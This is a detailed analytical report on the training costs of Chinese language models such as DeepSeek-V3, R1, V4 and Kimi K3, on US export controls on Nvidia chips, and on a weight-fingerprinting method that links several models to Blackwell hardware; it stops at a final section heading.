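| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main run on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
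| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 states that its training cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Many readers missed this. When V3 came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model, at least by 2024 standards, for less than $6 million. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the cited numbers were "not yet true", but clarified that he meant the public's reading of them, because DeepSeek had been explicit about the limits.

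The basic formula provides a check on the claim. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the main run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that averages 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 35% of the H800's BF16 peak, which is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume. It is about 17% of the faster FP8 peak, an unremarkable rate.

DeepSeek's later figures agree with its original ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a daily training speed at which 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. That speed also matches the arithmetic per chip that DeepSeek measured.

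All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent. DeepSeek released the weights, so outsiders can check the model's size, but they can't check how much text it was trained on. Still, a large understatement would be hard to hide. For the main run to have cost ten times the reported amount, DeepSeek would have had to train on 148 trillion tokens, more than four times what it used for V4 over a year later, or run its chips at 3.5% of their BF16 peak. If it had trained on twice as much text as it reported, the run would have cost about $11 million.

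Other developers' figures suggest V3's speed was ordinary. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on 15 trillion tokens in 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, which works out to a speed of 33% of the chips' BF16 peak. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million GPU-hours and 15 trillion tokens for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, which gives about 30%.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that training V3 took 2.9e24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below the reported total. It concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the known scaling laws. This check is weaker than it looks because the estimate gets the amount of training data nearly right by coincidence. It multiplies V3's 671 billion total parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the true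 amount. V3 actually trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, so the rule didn't determine how much data it used.

The hourly price is less certain than the number of GPU hours. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $2 is an assumed rental price. At the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu use, the same hours cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The $5.6 million figure is plausible for the final training run of V3, and DeepSeek never claimed that it covered more than that.

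### DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M1

DeepSeek published the cost of its reasoning model, R1, in 2025, months after releasing it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the work took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 each. R1-Zero, the version trained without worked solutions, took 101,000 of those GPU-hours, running on 512 chips for about 198 hours. R1 itself took 41,000, running on 512 chips for about 80 hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000.

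The published training cost for R1 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3. The reinforcement learning started from the finished V3 base model, so training R1 from scratch would cost about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also tested its methods beforehand on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and does not give the cost of those tests.

The reinforcement learning that DeepSeek describes would fit easily into the reported hours. R1-Zero trained for at least 8,000 steps. Suppose each step used 512 attempts of about 6,000 tokens, the average length of the mathematics answers in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data. Generating an attempt takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes another 6, for a total of about 7e21 FLOP over the whole stage. That is 2% of what 512 chips could do in 198 hours at their BF16 peak. Denain and Wu's appendix uses 1–10% of peak for reinforcement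 learning, so the reported time is reasonable and leaves room for longer attempts.

The $4.6 million figure for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking has a much weaker source. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* traces it to CNBC, which cited one source familiar with the matter. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2025, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that it "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments make up a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

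Yang neither confirmed the figure nor offered another. It is also unclear whether the $4.6 million covers the K2 base model, the reasoning training that turned it into K2 Thinking, or both. At $2 per GPU-hour it would buy 2.3 million GPU-hours, and at V3's speed those would provide about 2.8e24 FLOP, slightly less than V3's main run. V3's speed is a fair comparison because a Moonshot executive said that the company also used H800s, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025). The figure is therefore about the right size for pre-training a model of V3's class, though this calculation can't confirm it.

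MiniMax put the cost of reinforcement learning for its M1 model at about $530,000. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 512 H800s for three weeks, which works out to the reported 258,048 GPU-hours, at a little over $2 each. But MiniMax built M1 from an earlier model, and the $530,000 excludes both that model's original training and the 7.5 trillion tokens of additional pre-training that came before the reinforcement learning. With 46 billion active parameters, the additional pre-training took about 2.1e24 FLOP. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost $4.7 million, nearly nine times as much as the reinforcement learning.

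| Model | Figure | Who stated it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek | The final run, including post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning and data creation, starting from V3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.6 million | CNBC's unnamed source | Unclear |
| MiniMax-M1 | $530,000 | MiniMax | Reinforcement learning only |

### Estimating DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

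No official training cost for DeepSeek-V4 has emerged, but the V4 report gives enough to estimate one. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The basic formula gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7e24 FLOP

That is about three times V3's compute. The price depends on how busy the chips were and what they cost per hour. The table uses the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, and the H800's BF16 peak:

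| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.8 million | $12 million | $16 million | $23 million |
| 25% | 10.9 million | $16 million | $22 million | $33 million |
| 15% | 18.2 million | $27 million | $36 million | $55 million |

If DeepSeek's chips ran as fast as they did for V3, the 35% row applies, and V4-Pro's pre-training cost about $16 million at V3's price. DeepSeek had another year to improve its software, so the bottom row looks too pessimistic for H800s. But DeepSeek hasn't said which chips it used for pre-training, and a different chip would change both the speed and the price.

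By the same method, V4-Flash's 2.5e24 FLOP would cost between $3 million and $14 million. At V3's speed and price, they would cost about $4 million, less than V3 cost.

These estimates are probably somewhat low because they omit attention scores, the extension to million-token passages, and post-training. Extending V3 to longer passages added 4.5% to the hours of its main run, and V4's passages are up to eight times as long as V3's. Post-training has also become more elaborate. DeepSeek trains separate specialist versions of V4 for areas including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for each. It then trains a single model to imitate them all.

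DeepSeek does not report how many GPU-hours it used to train the specialist models. If there were four, and each took as much compute as R1, scaled up for V4-Pro's larger number of active parameters, they would use about 780,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.6 million. That would add 10% to the cost of training V4-Pro at V3's speed. The true figure could be higher because agent tasks can take far longer than mathematics problems.

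Post-training can also continue after release. Cunningham (2026) reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek's July 2026 update of V4-Flash kept the April model's size and design, and that its gains came from additional post-training. DeepSeek says the updated Flash substantially outperforms the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks. A cost estimate for the April model would leave out the compute used for this additional post-training.

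The estimate for Kimi K3 is more uncertain because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. Cunningham assumes 104 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, the amount that the Chinese company Meituan reported for its LongCat 2.0 model. He estimates about 2.4e25 FLOP, though the basic formula gives 2.2e25 with those inputs. At 2.2e25 FLOP, the ranges in the V4 table would put the cost of K3's pre-training between $26 million and $123 million, with a middle estimate of about $49 million. Each trillion tokens above or below the assumed 35 trillion would change the middle estimate by $1.4 million.

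### Final runs and whole research budgets

R&D compute is all the computing used to develop models, including the final training run, experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used those documents to work out how small a share of that spending went to final training runs.

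They compared each company's R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the models it released over a period starting one quarter later, since developers spend the money months before a release. For each model, they took the training compute from Epoch AI's database, or used a range if the developer had disclosed too little, and converted it to dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any uncertain FLOP counts. Each repetition used the same price and utilisation for every model, on the grounds that these depend mostly on the market and the period. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

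| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Comparing only final runs understates OpenAI's spending advantage. Its final runs cost 15 to 18 times as much as those of MiniMax or Z.ai, but its R&D compute budget was 23 to 35 times as large.

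The shares are rough, especially MiniMax's, which depends heavily on the cost of the video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that cost at $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two, but this is too low because they could not also remove spending on Hailuo's experiments from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers computing services it bought from others but not hardware it owns. Its real R&D total is probably larger.

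The shares also refer to spending rather than FLOP. Experiments keep chips less busy than a carefully planned final run, because researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs. Final runs would therefore make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Followers might spend a larger share on final runs because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this pattern, and in February 2026 Anthropic attributed more exchanges with Claude to it than to any other company. Z.ai doesn't fit, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. Cunningham, writing about a model of K3's size, likewise guesses that the final run takes a fifth or less of the compute used in a development programme.

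If final training runs made up a share of DeepSeek's R&D compute within the range of these three companies, V3's $5.6 million would imply $25 million to $58 million in total. The final runs for V4-Pro and V4-Flash would together cost $27 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, which would imply $120 million to $290 million. These estimates are rough because the ratios compare a company's yearly spending with everything it released, and much of the research a company pays for also benefits later models.

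The larger of DeepSeek's two FP8 tests suggests what the excluded research cost. If that 230-billion-parameter model used the same share of its parameters per token as V3, its FP8 and BF16 runs together took about 4% as many FLOP as V3's main run. DeepSeek had many other design choices to test. It kept the cost down by testing each technique extensively on small models, with minimal tuning at large scale, before combining the techniques in a single full run.

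The reported cost of V3 also leaves out staff pay. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 people in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. If the average employee earned $150,000, the payroll would be over $22 million a year, four times the reported cost of V3.

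### What DeepSeek spent on hardware

Patel and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, and they put the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believed that the two companies had access to around 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

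DeepSeek has not confirmed these outside estimates. Its own paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describes a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but says that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000. DeepSeek could still have many more chips in total, since Patel and colleagues describe chips spread across several sites and shared between trading, research, training and serving users.

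The $1.6 billion estimate, even if it is right, doesn't contradict the $5.6 million, because the first is the price of the whole fleet and the second is the rent on a tenth of its best chips for less than two months. In one year, 20,000 H800s and H100s provide 175 million GPU-hours, and V3 used 1.6% of that. Spreading both of SemiAnalysis' cost estimates over 50,000 chips and four years gives about $1.45 per chip-hour, so if four years is the right period, DeepSeek's assumed $2 wasn't unusually low.

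Buying the hardware to repeat V3's run would cost much more than renting it. At SemiAnalysis' average of $32,000 per chip, including servers, 2,048 chips would cost about $66 million. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that a network for that many chips costs $9 million, more than the reported cost of training the model.

R1's first paper didn't mention how much compute DeepSeek had used, and Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that the number would reveal more chips than the company had suggested. DeepSeek later published the number, which was 512 chips for less than two weeks in total. This removes one reason for believing their estimate of DeepSeek's fleet, but doesn't disprove the estimate.

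### Comparing V3 with American models

A fair comparison covers only each model's final training run and uses the same price per GPU-hour. Few American developers publish the figures needed for this, and those that do mostly publish them for open models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

| Model | Released | GPU-hours | Active parameters | Cost at $2 |
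|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 30.8 million (H100) | 405 billion | $62 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.8 million (H800) | 37 billion | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2.1 million (H100) | 5 billion | $4.2 million |

V3 took one-eleventh as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1 405B and has one-eleventh as many active parameters. The two models trained on almost the same amount of text, and their chips did about the same amount of arithmetic per second, so the whole difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek's chips had slower links than Meta's H100s and had to handle the extra traffic that experts create. Its work on FP8 and communication let them match the H100s but not outperform them.

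By this measure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b cost even less, at $4.2 million. That doesn't mean OpenAI can build its models for that amount, because the company had already paid for the research and for stronger models to learn from. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

The evidence for reasoning models is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took 4e25 FLOP to train, ten times its estimate for R1. It calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate", based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training took relatively little compute. It also regards many claims about how cheap R1 was as overstated.

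Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 fit the normal trend of falling costs. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, six months before V3, cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Patel and colleagues. They say that the compute needed for a given capability usually falls fourfold each year, and that Amodei believes it can fall as much as tenfold.

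Those numbers allow a rough test of the argument. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a model of equal quality should have cost $15 million six months later at the fourfold rate, or $9.5 million at the tenfold rate. V3's $5.6 million is lower than both, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. If Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 is almost on the faster trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 is about three to four and a half times cheaper than the trend predicts.

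V3 was also somewhat weaker than Sonnet. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, against 50.8% for Sonnet's October 2024 version, and 59.1% against 65.0% on the science questions of GPQA. The two models were level on MMLU, and V3 was well ahead on competition mathematics. A weaker model should cost less to train, which brings V3 closer to the trend.

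*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) instead argues that better algorithms could keep improving models even if compute stopped growing, because V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with a fraction of the GPU-hours on inferior chips. That saving is far ahead of the trend, since a fourfold improvement per year predicts less than a twofold saving over the five months between the two releases. But Meta had chosen a dense design when sparser ones already existed, so much of the gap reflects that choice.

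Amodei's argument supports the general trend better than it supports V3's exact position on it. Outsiders can't check the starting point because Anthropic has not published Sonnet's GPU-hours. Patel and colleagues agree with him that falling costs are normal, and say American labs had been training in FP8 for some time. They still credit DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination of cost and capability, and expected Western labs to copy its improvements almost immediately.

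*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

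## The chips Chinese developers train on and the rules that restrict them

Since 2022, the US government has repeatedly changed the chip ban that Liang complained about. Chinese companies could often buy a chip one year but only rent or smuggle it the next. Whether a Chinese model is evidence that the controls have worked or failed therefore depends on when its developer trained it and on which chips.

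### The rules in order

Before the controls, China accounted for a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Fortune (2024). The rules come mainly from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls:

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responds with the H800, which keeps the H100's arithmetic speed but has slower links.
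- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens the controls, and the H800 now needs a licence too. The rules also cover companies outside China whose headquarters or parent company is Chinese. Nvidia designs a much slower chip, the H20.
- April 2025: The government requires licences for the H20 as well. In July it says it will grant them.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, which has the H100's peak speed and more memory. BIS changes its rules to allow this in January 2026.
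- 19 November 2026: BIS requires licences for data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the first two steps aim to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The US government takes 25% of H20 and H200 sales, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have stayed off limits throughout.

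China also blocks imports of Blackwell chips while it builds up its own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A Chinese developer that brings these chips into the country can therefore break both US and Chinese rules.

### Renting chips abroad

The 2023 rules barred exports of chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they didn't specify whether that covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold time on them to a Chinese customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that a company supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules because it shipped nothing to the user.

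Chinese companies took advantage of this. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025 (Fernholz, *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*). Not all of them served Chinese customers, but one installation planned for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would have about 36,000 Blackwell chips, many times the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

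The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now claims that the 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a law giving it this power. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls the control "new" and "a logical extension of existing controls". Shortly before the rule came out, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* concluded that renting Blackwell chips abroad did not appear to be illegal, and pointed to a deal between Tencent and the American company Oracle.

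### What the November 2026 rule requires

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 in BF16 this gives:

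989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. Blackwell chips are faster, so about 300 GB200s reach it. Linked data centres that share work are counted together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The limit is low enough to matter for large training runs. At 35% utilisation, 300 GB200s would need about 14 months to pre-train V4-Pro. They could pre-train V4-Flash, which took about a quarter as much arithmetic, in under four months, so a single legal rental is still enough to pre-train a smaller model.

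The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre that was serving Chinese customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, are exempt.

Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but the rule's own summary lists only five countries. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have foreign factories make advanced chips for them.

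The timing is partly due to a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the US and Singaporean governments have investigated. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Tencent and Alibaba executives expect Chinese AI developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips.

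### How starting values reveal a chip

Three days before BIS announced the rule, the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence that leading Chinese developers use Blackwell chips. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (12 November 2026), by the group's leader, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, draws its evidence entirely from the models' published weights.

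Before training starts, a pseudorandom number generator gives every weight a starting value. Its output looks random, but a single number, the seed, determines all of it, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. The GPU fills billions of weights by splitting the job among many parallel workers, called threads. Each thread produces its own sequence of numbers, and the threads take turns filling the next position.

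Here is a small case with three or four threads. "B2" means the second number from thread B.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

The same seed gives the same sequences, but from the fourth position onwards the numbers appear in different places, so the pattern shows how many threads filled the table.

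For large tables of weights, PyTorch, the most common software for training, uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The number of cores differs between generations:

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 server version, H200, H800) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | 152 | 311,296 |

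Training then changes nearly all the weights, which is why the method took some work. A few keep their starting values almost exactly, such as those reserved for words that the model never met in training. The others keep a weak statistical relationship to their starting values, which is measurable because there are so many of them. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, describes the search in three steps:

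1. Try many seeds and thread counts, and generate the starting values that each combination would have produced.
2. Keep the combination that best matches the traces in the published weights.
3. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights left out of the search.

A search that tries enough combinations will find some that match by luck. DePue's search tried about 6 trillion combinations, so he expected the best lucky match to be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. For the six models he attributes to Blackwell, the strongest evidence for each ranges from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, which rules out luck.

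Fakti's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* also describes running the generator on real chips for two models. For V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 complete rows of the starting weights bit for bit, and an H100 did not. The Kimi K3 test used a rented GB200.

### Six models from four developers

The table shows the successive models of the four developers whose newest models match Blackwell.

| Developer | Model | Released | Match |
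|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | Hopper |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper |
| MiniMax | M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
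| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so the six models may come from only five separate training runs. Moonshot had probably used Blackwell chips before K3. Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks earlier, is built on older weights trained on Hopper chips but contains a small part that matches Blackwell's B200 or B300.

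Other Chinese developers show no such change. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match the Hopper pattern. He found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning clusters of chips designed specifically for AI.

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. This is good evidence that the method works, although always answering "Hopper" would also score well if most of those models were trained on Hopper. At least one, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, was trained partly on Blackwell GB200 chips, and it matched the 152-core pattern. Together with the tests on real chips, this makes the Blackwell readings convincing.

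Five of the six models could instead have been trained on AMD's MI300X, which also needs a licence for export to China. The chip produces the same layouts if an engineer configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. DePue excluded this possibility for V4-Flash by examining 377 values where AMD and Nvidia chips give slightly different results in one calculation. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely for them because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

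### How many chips

DePue estimated the size of each training cluster from the basic formula for training compute, assuming 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash).

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Most likely number | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
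| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, against the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But V3's main run averaged 35% of its chips' BF16 peak, the same utilisation that DePue assumed, so this check can't show whether 35% is right for other models. If V4-Pro's chips achieved 15%, it would have needed more than twice as many as at 35%.

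V4-Pro's 9.7e24 FLOP would take 1,400 GB200s for 90 days or 2,100 for 60 days at 35% utilisation, slightly below DePue's estimate. For K3, Cunningham's assumptions give 3,200 to 4,900 GB200s, above DePue's best estimate but within his range. DePue's group says it is not confident in its chip counts, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

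At $70,000 per chip, the price implied by the ByteDance installation in Malaysia, the five clusters would together cost more than half a billion dollars. Renting would be far cheaper. V4-Pro would need about 3.1 million GPU-hours on GB200s, which would cost $22 million at $7.19 an hour, the rental price of the similar B300 in November 2026. This matches the middle estimate for H800s, so the switch to Blackwell doesn't much change what V4-Pro probably cost.

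### What the fingerprint can't settle

The fingerprint identifies the chip that created a model's starting weights, but a developer could then train the model on a different chip or on several kinds. Unemployment Labs therefore says only that its findings support the inference that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, while press reports, including Fernholz's, state it as fact. The inference is reasonable because developers normally create the starting weights on the cluster that will train the model.

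The weights also can't show where the chips were, how the developer got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. A model trained in a rented Malaysian data centre would have the same fingerprint as one trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai.

Press coverage in the weeks after publication mentions no outside reproduction, and the sources The Vanguard reviewed include no comment from the companies. Other researchers could check the work, because the weights are public and the chips can be rented. *SeedPrints*, a separate paper on identifying models by their random seed, supports the premise. It finds that biases from the starting values remain detectable throughout training, but it doesn't test whether they reveal the hardware.

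### Smuggling

US officials had already accused two of the four developers of using Blackwell chips. In February 2026 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on them, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official also expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs of American chips, but the starting weights still contained some.

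The government says that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. If so, the systems were smuggled, but the rentals may have been legal at the time. Officials offered no public evidence for either accusation, and they have an interest in showing that the controls need to be stricter.

Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it sells the chips and could be liable for violations. After press reports that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia called such stories far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026 Culper, a research firm that profits when shares in the companies it criticises fall, argued that a significant part of Nvidia's revenue came from Chinese demand, met through remote data centres or smuggling.

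Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) covers only the months after the controls tightened in 2025. At about $32,000 per chip, SemiAnalysis' average for DeepSeek's fleet, $1 billion would buy about 31,000 chips. Fernholz reports that Epoch AI, which has no commercial stake in the trade, estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. At the same price, those would cost $64 billion. The longer period explains only part of the gap.

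Even the lower figure would be enough for the models in DePue's study. At $70,000 each, $1 billion buys about 14,000 Blackwell chips, and his best estimates for the five clusters total 6,600 to 9,250 chips. It is hard for export controls to prevent a single training run because one run needs few chips compared with the size of the trade.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026. The Ascend 950 generation has an announced peak of 1e15 FLOP per second in FP8, about half that of an H100. If all 750,000 chips reach that speed, they would equal about 380,000 H100s, far fewer than Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips.

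Chinese data centres are also much smaller than the largest American ones. The site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in the Memphis area.

Huawei plans to make enough Ascend chips for DeepSeek to train a model of V4-Pro's size. At 35% utilisation, the run would take about 7,000 Ascend 950s for 90 days, or 1% of the planned output. Getting thousands of them to work together reliably is harder. According to August 2025 reports cited by Tom's Hardware, Huawei's servers could not handle training for DeepSeek's planned R2 model, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run its models. The Decoder also mentions earlier reports that DeepSeek had struggled with the performance of Huawei's chips.

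DeepSeek is reportedly training its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Success would go well beyond what those reports describe, but "trained on Ascend" could mean anything from the whole run to a stage of post-training. DeepSeek's published weights might help settle this, because signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips would contradict a claim that the company had used only Huawei chips from the start.

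### Progress without restricted chips

DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence about the export controls than its reputation suggests. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until October 2023. V3 therefore provides little evidence about training on the much slower H20, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally import for most of 2024 and 2025.

The six newer models can't be used as examples of progress without restricted chips, unless their developers created the starting weights on Blackwell and then trained on other chips. But the fingerprints don't show that these developers needed Blackwell. At V3's speed, V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken 7.8 million GPU-hours, or about 33 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek and High-Flyer. Better chips would have helped more with the experiments before the final run,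 which use most of a developer's compute and can't be detected in the published weights.

The H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same fingerprint, so a match to Nvidia's Hopper chips doesn't show which of them a model was trained on. A recent model from Alibaba or Z.ai could have been trained on chips bought legally before October 2023, smuggled H100s, H200s sold with Washington's approval in 2026, or any of these rented abroad.

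LongCat-2.0 is the best candidate for a large model trained without restricted Nvidia chips. Meituan reported training it on more than twice as much text as V3, and its weights show no sign of Nvidia hardware. But the phrase "AI ASIC superpods" doesn't identify the manufacturer, and finding no trace of Nvidia hardware is weaker evidence than finding a match, because Nvidia chips running different software could also leave no trace.

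## How fast algorithms improve, and how much of that depends on compute

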